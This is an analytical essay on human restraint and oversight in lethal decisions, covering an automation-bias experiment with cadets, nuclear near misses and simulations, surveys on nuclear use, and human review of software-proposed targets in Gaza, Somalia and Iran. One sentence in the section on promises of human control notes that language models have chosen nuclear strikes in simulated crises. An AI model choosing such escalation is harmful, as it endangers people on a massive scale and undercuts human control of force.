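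How well the adviser had been tested influenced the cadets more than whether it was an AI or a human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, but the difference between AI advice (6.5%) and human advice (6.1%) was not significant. The 702 members of the public showed no significant difference in either comparison. Some of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a readiness to accept advice from any source, human or machine.

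To measure mistakes, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

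The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all these rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right. People could follow wrong advice only when it was given, which was about half the time, so these percentages are about half the actual error rate. The cadets would have received wrong advice in some 258 rounds, and 20 errors in 258 is 7.8%. For the public, 143 errors in 796 rounds is 18.0%. Both rates are close to the predictions in the last row, which come from a statistical model of 870 rounds with wrong advice that also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By this more useful measure, the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12 and the public between one in five and one in six.

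Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But judging by the numbers of rounds, they seem to have counted everyone who kept an answer after correct advice, including people who had been right from the start. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, so 229 unchanged answers would mean that they kept their first answer 89% of the time. Most had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no advice to reject, so the 45% figure does not measure how often people distrusted correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

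The cadets were also better at the task. They had correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not explain it. Training might, but the study did not randomly assign people to West Point. The cadets had chosen the Army, knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

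The comparison has other weaknesses. The public sample was surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar systems were widespread, and came from several countries. Only 43% of its members were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were not yet officers, and no lives depended on their answers to the 12-minute survey. The study could not measure errors of omission, because everyone who could revise an answer had just received advice.

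The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any army would accept in a working system. If Lyell and Coiera are right about highly accurate aids, the same cadets might check less carefully after months with a system that rarely failed. So could a Patriot crew, or officers reviewing ground targets that software has proposed.

### Holding fire with a minute to decide

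The Patriot crews thought their targets were unmanned missiles, so they could hardly have shown a resistance to killing another human being. The men on the Vincennes expected to kill a pilot, but they believed he was about to attack them. Many people who would have spared Orwell's half-dressed soldier would have fired in both situations. The West Point experiment did not require anyone to fire. Its reported results also do not separate how often cadets mistook friends for enemies from how often they mistook enemies for friends, although only the first mistake could lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft.

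This evidence mostly tests judgement under time pressure, and whether a person has enough information and control to act on that judgement. Rogers waited but received false reports, and the Patriot director wanted to wait but gave an order that caused a missile to launch. None of the evidence therefore shows whether operators have an inborn reluctance to kill. Reluctance could have helped the Tornado's crew if it had delayed the launch until the computer reclassified the aircraft, but the same delay could have let a real missile through.

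The case for keeping a person in such a system depends on how accurately that person judges. The captain of the Sides shows that someone with a clearer view and less pressure can judge correctly. The cadets' results suggest that skilled people can catch most of a machine's errors when they can check its answer. Neither example supports a rule that only requires someone to be present. Hawley wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even though officials may count "a warm body" at the controls as human control. When a crew has only a minute, much of the restraint has to come from people who made decisions long before the alarm. For the Tornado, these included the people who set the computer's criteria and the people who taught the crew to trust it.

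## People with nuclear weapons in their charge

Campaigners who want a person in every decision to use force often tell the story of Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided the report was false. He had only minutes to judge a computer's mistaken classification, as did the Patriot crews who misjudged theirs in 2003.

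### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. He worked at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow that received data from Oko, a satellite network that monitored American missile fields. A Soviet jet had recently shot down a Korean airliner, and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly expected an American attack, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

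Shortly after midnight a siren sounded. The system reported one intercontinental missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's duty was to pass the warning up the chain of command so that the leadership could decide, before the missiles landed, whether to fire back. Thirty years later he told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting the warning. He was sure that none of his superiors would dispute a report of an attack. He telephoned headquarters, said the system had malfunctioned, and waited to find out whether he was right.

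No missiles came. RFE/RL reported that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, and that the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Colleagues monitoring the satellite images had seen no missile, although the rules gave the computer's reading precedence. Ground radars also found nothing in the minutes that followed. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". He was never certain, and put the odds of being right at about even.

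### Doubt about the evidence

Apart from the gut feeling, Petrov's reasons were all grounds for thinking that no missiles were coming, and none was an objection to killing Americans. If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles and the radars had confirmed them, the same reasoning would have led him to report an attack. He is more like the analyst who recognises a length of drainpipe than like Orwell, who knew whom he was sparing.

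Someone who thinks the odds of an attack are even might report that he is unsure, but Petrov reported a malfunction, probably because he weighed the harm each mistake could do as well as the evidence. If he passed on a false alarm, Soviet leaders might start a war that killed many millions of people. Dismissing a real attack would leave them less time to retaliate, but the missiles would land anyway, and retaliation would destroy American cities while saving few Soviet ones. A Patriot crew can't reason this way, because waiting may let a missile through.

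Petrov said "I didn't want to make a mistake", which could mean that he dreaded causing a war or only that he wanted to do his job properly. Reluctance to have so many deaths on his conscience may well have influenced him, but we can't distinguish it in his account from ordinary prudence, which could have led an officer with no particular horror of killing to make the same decision.

Petrov also told the BBC that at first he could not move. Freezing did no harm, because headquarters was waiting for his assessment.

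### The people above Petrov

Petrov did not control any missiles. His report would have gone to the commanders of the warning system, then to the General Staff, and finally to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would have had to decide how to respond. In 2006, when a citizens' group honoured Petrov at the United Nations, Russia's mission there said that nobody could have decided to launch on data from a single system, because radars and intelligence reports had to confirm the satellite data.

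Russia had an obvious interest in denying that its arsenal had ever come close to an accidental launch, but the radars were a real check, and they showed nothing. By contrast, the political scientist Sharon Weiner (2023) says in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by telling his commander about five missiles. That would have required everyone above him to accept the report. Petrov believed they would have, and Andropov's government was frightened enough to make this plausible, but nobody knows how likely it was.

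A false warning can travel some way up the chain of command without causing a war. In November 1979 a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack got into the American early warning system, and the warning centre sent out an alert. Officers then checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. People further up the chain found the error, so nobody at the bottom had to disbelieve the computer.

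Petrov thought it mattered who was on duty. Weiner quotes him as saying, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." He had trained as an engineer and described his colleagues as professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. If he was right, his technical training protected the world, much as better training might have protected the Tornado from the Patriot crew. But according to Russia Matters, he also said that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism".

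Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely and at first praised him, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. He thought the faults he had exposed embarrassed senior officers and scientists. This treatment was unlikely to encourage the next duty officer to overrule the computer.

### The torpedo on B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and it was so hot inside that some sailors fainted. In the popular version, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov saved the world by refusing to consent. Arkhipov was the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade and happened to be aboard.

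Witnesses disagree about Arkhipov's part in the decision not to fire the nuclear torpedo aboard the submarine B-59. The story comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer on B-59, whose account appears in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that they would blast the Americans and die doing it. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted both Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov describes neither a vote nor a lone refusal by Arkhipov. Arkhipov's part is larger in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers: Annihilation narrowly averted*, where he tells Savitsky that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, has not been met.

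Arkhipov described a different danger in a talk in Moscow, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997). After B-59 had surfaced, an American aircraft turned powerful searchlights on the bridge and blinded the men there. Arkhipov said the captain might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive. Once submerged, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

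This talk is Arkhipov's only known public statement about B-59, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that holds the translated documents. He was angry that the torpedo story had come out and saw it as part of a plot to defame Soviet commanders, so he had a motive to play it down. Orlov was recalling a few chaotic minutes decades after they happened, and the archive calls his description of the order to prepare the torpedo "controversial".

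Both versions of Arkhipov's role concern whether a war had started. In one he applies a rule about the hull, and in the other he worries that the captain will misread an aircraft's behaviour. No one in either version objects to killing the crews of the American ships.

### Why near misses cannot give a rate

We couldn't work out from these stories how often people hold back, even if every detail were certain. No crisis since 1945 has led to nuclear war, so the record contains only crises in which somebody held back or something else prevented a launch. The record of drone strikes, by contrast, leaves out the strikes that crews called off.

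Imagine 1,000 possible histories of the Cold War. Each contains four crises in which one person's decision determines whether a nuclear war begins.

| Chance that each person holds back | Histories that avoid nuclear war, out of 1,000 | Share of people who held back, as recorded in those histories |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 815 | 100% |
| 80% | about 410 | 100% |
| 50% | about 63 | 100% |

A historian in any possible history without a nuclear war would find four people who held back and none who did not. She could not tell from those four cases whether officers were generally careful or the world had been very lucky.

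The absence of war is some evidence of restraint, since peace is about 13 times as likely in the first row as in the last. But the comparison depends on how many crises there were and whether each really depended on one person. If the radars would have prevented a Soviet launch in 1983 whatever Petrov said, the peace that followed is little evidence of how careful duty officers are. The inference is also less straightforward if a nuclear war would have left no historians, because nobody could ever observe a failure.

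Weiner makes the related criticism that people usually conclude from these stories that the system "fails safe" because cooler heads prevail. She follows the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas in crediting luck instead. In one of her examples, which involves no human restraint, hydrogen bombs that fell by accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 probably should have exploded but didn't. George Lee Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, thought the world had escaped through skill, luck and, mostly, divine intervention.

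### Fifteen minutes as president

Unlike the historical record, experiments can include people who choose to launch. Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries an American president's launch codes. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and collected data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

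The journalist Julian Borger (2021) described his experience as a participant in *'15 minutes to save the world'*. He put on a headset and found himself in the Oval Office. A siren went off, and a silent military officer led him to a bunker, where a voice reported that Russia had launched 299 missiles, probably at American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. The clock stood at 12 minutes and 44 seconds, and a general told him that he would lose the whole land-based missile force if he did not decide before it ran out. The officer laid out three options.

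| Option | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|
| Limited strike on missile silos and major submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full-scale strike on Russian nuclear forces | 10–25 million |
| Strike that also hits war industries and the leadership | 30–45 million |

Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and his aides said they could not be sure. He rejected all three options and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons only if the first missiles landed, which would confirm that the warning was correct. His reasoning was close to Petrov's and required only an unwillingness to kill Russians by mistake, not mercy towards them.

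Few others did the same. Kütt told Borger that most participants had picked an escalatory option and that "only very few decided not to respond". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles later summarized an interview with Weiner and put the share who launched at two-thirds, even when participants had heard that the alarm might be false. The two accounts differ slightly, and neither gives the number of participants. A delayed order like Borger's may count as a launch in one but not the other. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have since deposited the transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive as *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can check these accounts.

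Two-thirds is a poor estimate of what a real president would do. The participants knew that nobody would die, which may have made launching easier. But a real president would feel far more fear and might have little practice. The researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision.

The participants' reasons are more informative. Weiner said that people wanted more information but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to choose an option just to get it over with. Borger felt almost overwhelming pressure to choose one of the three options. Nobody had forbidden him to do nothing, but that option wasn't on any of the sheets of paper.

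In a separate survey experiment by Weiner and her colleagues, more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as an option than when they saw only strikes with different death tolls, as she explained in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. The people who switched were mostly those who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They apparently wanted to refuse but didn't think of it. As in the Belgian experiments on refusal, people may have had some reluctance but no obvious way to express it.

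### A strike on an Iranian city

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a survey in which Americans considered using nuclear weapons first, against a city, in a war that the United States could win without them. In the scenario, Iran had started the war and had already killed more than 10,000 American service members, according to War on the Rocks. The president could invade and lose about 20,000 more American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to force a surrender. Sagan and Valentino varied how many Iranian civilians the bomb would kill.

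About 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. If the president had ordered the strike, about 59% would have approved in either case. If everyone who preferred the strike also approved of it, about 11% of respondents approved of the strike that would kill two million without preferring it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the level of approval for killing two million people was the study's most shocking finding.

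Deliberately bombing a city to kill its inhabitants is unlawful, so these respondents were unwilling to hold back from an unlawful attack. The survey is therefore direct evidence about discriminate restraint, which ought to be strongest against such attacks.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and ran a much larger version for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In autumn 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults through a website that pays research participants, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. They divided the respondents among 14 versions of the story, which differed in how many American troops would die if the ground war continued.

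| American troop deaths if the ground war continues | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Sagan and Valentino) | 56% | 48% |
| Not mentioned (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*) | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*) | 50% | 35.9% |

Fewer people chose the strike with 40,000 American lives at stake than Sagan and Valentino found in 2017 with 20,000. The samples and the stories differed, so we can't tell whether Americans had become more restrained. About 70% of the choices in the newer study were for continuing the ground war, and many respondents wrote that killing civilians was wrong even if it saved soldiers who had accepted the risks of combat.

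Support for a nuclear strike depended little on how many people the bomb would kill. With few American lives at stake, respondents supported two strikes about equally, although one would kill 20 times as many people as the other. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers, which would kill at least 1,000 civilians for each soldier saved. The difference in death tolls clearly affected support only when expected American losses were large enough for respondents to compare them with the deaths from the bomb. One respondent wrote that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok" but that two million was too many.

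People were also more willing to use a nuclear weapon once they were offered a less deadly strike. Later in the survey, everyone could choose among the ground war and both strikes. Among those who had at first seen only the strike that would kill two million, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. The increase included 169 people who had chosen the ground war and now accepted the less deadly strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain". When Slovic's team instead added the deadlier strike for people who had first seen the less deadly one, total support for a strike hardly changed, going from 31.6% to 32.2%. That counts against the decoy effect, in which a bad option makes another look attractive, which Scientific American had used to explain an early version of the result.

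Willingness to strike varied widely with punitive attitudes, which the researchers scored using questions about matters such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a strike. Republicans chose it about twice as often as Democrats, but most of that gap disappeared among people with similar scores. Women supported strikes more than men did whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, and less when it gave none, which suggests that they cared more about protecting the troops. Averages are a poor guide to one person's decision, and in the United States the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

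Restraint also had more than one source. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?*, used software to sort 2,423 of the respondents' written explanations into ten patterns of reasoning. People who wrote that a nuclear attack invites nuclear retaliation tended to choose the ground war. Their restraint came from fear of the consequences and might disappear if the enemy could not hit back. People who saw the bomb as retribution were more likely to choose the strike that killed two million.

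Members of the public will never make this decision, but their opinions may influence policymakers. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees. Public support made these policymakers significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. If public opinion also influences leaders, public approval of a strike would remove one of their reasons to hold back.

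### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person, partly out of concern about software such as the language models that have chosen nuclear strikes in simulated crises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The following month Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

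None of these promises is a treaty. The Lima statement created no inspections, and Biden left office two months later, so in 2026 it holds only if the governments in power choose to honour it. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance because they cannot examine the software in another country's command centre. Russia joined neither the 2022 declaration nor the Lima statement.

A government might also see an advantage in giving up human control, because a computer that would launch automatically could make its nuclear threats more convincing. Threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe because people expect the leader to hold back. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks tested this idea on British members of parliament and the public, using a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. They concluded that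 the risk of states using automated launch for coercion is worth taking seriously.

The promises also give little guidance on how the person should decide. An American president in a bunker, with 12 minutes to choose among three strike options, would satisfy all of them. In January 2026 Donald Trump told the New York Times that the one thing that could limit his power on the world stage was "My own morality. My own mind." In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente don't want to rely on a president's morality and mind alone. They want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" printed on the same page as the strike options, in the same format.

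## Human approval of targets proposed by software in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Many participants in the nuclear experiments chose from the strikes they were given, and more of them declined to strike when that was a listed option. Officers who review targets proposed by software are in a similar position, except that the targets are real and an officer may approve dozens in a day. Most of the public evidence about how officers review these targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza, American strikes in Somalia and the American-Israeli war on Iran.

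### Finding a target and approving one

An intelligence analyst who finds a target herself builds the case from fragments, such as an intercepted call or a photograph of a building, and learns where the case is weak as she builds it. When a decision-support system assembles the case and shows her a finished proposal, she has to find the flaws in a case she did not build, and the reasons for doubt may not be on her screen.

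Software also speeds up approvals. A US Army targeting officer described the job to Bloomberg in 2024 as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with the Maven software, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes.

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using algorithms in targeting. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and the software company Palantir took its place (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). One part of the programme detects vehicles and people in video. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other data. It lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The system can suggest targets and help rank the ways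 of hitting them, and it uses Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

Maven doesn't replace the American procedure for approving a strike. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes a six-phase cycle, from setting the commander's aims to assessing the damage. Staff are supposed to catch a wrong target in the second phase, target development, before the commander decides in the fourth. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command. Albergotti also describes a final check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. An optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

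If a military building has become a school since someone entered it in the database, only some of the checks would reveal the change.

| Check | What people ask | Would it reveal the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Is this a lawful target, and is the information current? | Yes, if someone looks at recent images |
| Target vetting (optional) | Is the underlying intelligence accurate? | Yes, if done properly |
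| Legal review | Is the target, as described, lawful? | Not if the description is out of date |
| Last look before the strike | Does anything about the site seem odd? | Only if reviewers compare old and new images |
| Commander's decision | Should we strike it, and when? | Only if someone has passed on a doubt |

Several people can therefore approve a strike even though nobody has looked at the building. Adding reviewers helps only if they have different information. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the mistake, all five would miss it about 3% of the time (0.5^5), but if they all read the same database entry, they would probably all miss it.

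### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of people approving targets proposed by software appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known militants to look for features such as membership of the same chat groups. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people.

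About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% were right. The army then approved the list for general use. From then on, the officers said, nobody required them to examine why the system had picked a man, and one said he had "zero added value as a human". They typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that he was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

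At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were wrongly identified as militants. Abraham's sources said the typical mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. Most of these people would be men, so checking for a man's voice or name would not catch them. The West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received, but they could see the aircraft for themselves.

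A reviewer horrified by killing could have spent longer on each name, but he would have needed the intelligence behind the score to know whom to spare. One officer doubted that his colleagues' feelings would have protected anyone. He told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He may have been right that a grieving soldier would choose worse targets, but making killing easier also removes a reason for operators to stop.

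The Israeli military denied the account. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its rules required analysts to independently check that each target met the conditions of international law and Israeli orders. Part of the dispute is about wording, because a database that scores people can produce a list of suspects whether or not anyone calls it predictive. Six anonymous officers said analysts mostly did not follow the rules, at least for junior militants, and the army has published no records that would settle whether they did.

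Stricter limits on civilian deaths might have saved more people than even a conscientious reviewer could. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and strikes on some senior commanders that were expected to kill more than 100. Software also alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where the army often bombed him. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel, had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, many strikes had gone ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths. The limit was sometimes five, and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said it had followed the law.

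The effect of the order is easy to see with 100 proposed targets, ten of them misidentified.

| | Misidentified people attacked | Bystander deaths the order permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective review, limit of 15 per strike | 10 | 1,500 | 1,510 |
| Perfect review, limit of 15 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| No effective review, limit of 5 | 10 | 500 | 510 |

These are ceilings, and many strikes killed fewer people than the order allowed. But at a limit of 15, a perfect reviewer would lower the ceiling by 11%, whereas cutting the limit to five would lower it by 66% even without a reviewer. The reviewer checks who the target is after someone else has decided how many other people may die with him, and a reviewer who follows that order has no ground to veto a strike over deaths within the limit. The reporting gives no veto rate for Lavender, and the 10% figure is the share of names that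 were wrong, not the share that reviewers removed.

### More strikes in Somalia

The account of Lavender rests on what officers remember doing. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) tried to examine results instead. The investigation, published on 18 November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, which records civilian casualties, compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. The date comes from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

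Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the main counts. The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

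Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but a difference of that size could well be chance, because one in seven of the earlier 64 strikes is only about nine.

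Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the standard for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and civilian deaths without Maven.

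Shabibi acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so nobody outside can compare those strikes with the rest. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. That seems right. The figures don't show that Maven increased harm either, although one would expect more strikes from software meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but, according to Bot Mutiny, offered no figures.

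Loosening the near-certainty rule resembles what happened in Gaza. An officer who was fairly sure that a house held only fighters had to refuse the strike under the old rule but could approve it under a looser one. If vetoes fell after 2017, we could not infer that officers had become less careful or trusted the software too much.

The investigation details an individual decision in only one attack, which took place in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off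 his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

Detecting a vehicle is much easier than working out who is in it. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander made the fatal mistake in the next step, when he had to judge who was inside. He had minutes at most, during a raid, to assess a vehicle that nobody had been watching. The software had given him another possible target but no indication of whether he should fire. Without Maven, the car might have driven past unseen.

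The early image recognition was also poor. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. People who expected little scrutiny of mistakes had less reason to check targets carefully.

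It is therefore unknown whether anyone reviewing a strike in Somalia knew enough to refuse it, and the investigation reports no veto rate. A new treaty might not make such records public. According to Bot Mutiny, the treaty on autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva would not cover systems like Maven, because its definition includes only systems that both select and attack a target.

### The school at Minab

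On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Just Security reports that the principal moved children into a prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents to pick them up. A second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed nearby.

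The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. By 2026 the walls were blue and pink and the asphalt had a sports field painted on it.

Counts of the dead differ.

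| Source | Dead |
|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 identified by name, including 123 children; 157 to 168 in total |
| Newsweek, November 2026 | 156, including 120 children |
| US senators, July 2026, citing reports | At least 175, including about 120 children |
| Iranian authorities, March 2026 | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* has the best-supported figures, because researchers spent months verifying names and ages. All the children they identified were 13 or younger, and the 34 adults included 26 members of the school's staff. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports the number given by the Iranian authorities and matches some of the names on published lists with labels on body bags and caskets.

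Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. But an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By 11 March the New York Times had reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. A few days earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told 60 Minutes that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). No evidence has emerged that anyone in the chain of command knew the building was a school, and military experts told Albergotti that it would have been removed from the target list if anyone had identified it as one.

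### A note outside the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the American database of foreign military sites, still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used that entry to create the coordinates for the strike.

An analyst had noticed the change in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. At least one other intelligence database was not connected either. The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

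Other people looked at the site after 2019 without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and asked what procedures analysts have for reporting a concern (Kaine, 2026). Each revalidation was a human approval, but if the reviewers worked from the old entry, repeating the review added nothing. The entry may have been neglected partly because Iran's navy was a low priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026).

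At Minab, as at Uruzgan, someone made the right observation, but in almost seven years it never reached the person with the authority to stop the strike.

### Warnings that did reach commanders

The 2019 note alone would have given the commanders little reason to refuse, but CNN reported in July 2026 that they had received other warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform on which staff developed targets contained alerts that the intelligence on sites in Iran was years old. Three sources told CNN that senior officers also received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). Analysts could not update everything in time, and the sites went onto the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said senior commanders had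 bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*).

These accounts are anonymous, and nobody outside the military has been able to read the investigation they describe. If they are accurate, a commander at Minab had enough information to hold back, even without knowing that the site was a school. The alerts warned that the intelligence was old, and he would have needed to treat that as a reason to remove a site from the targets until someone had looked at it again. The law also supports holding back in such a case, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Just Security argues that relying on years-old information about a fixed building visible in commercial satellite images is hard to reconcile with that duty.

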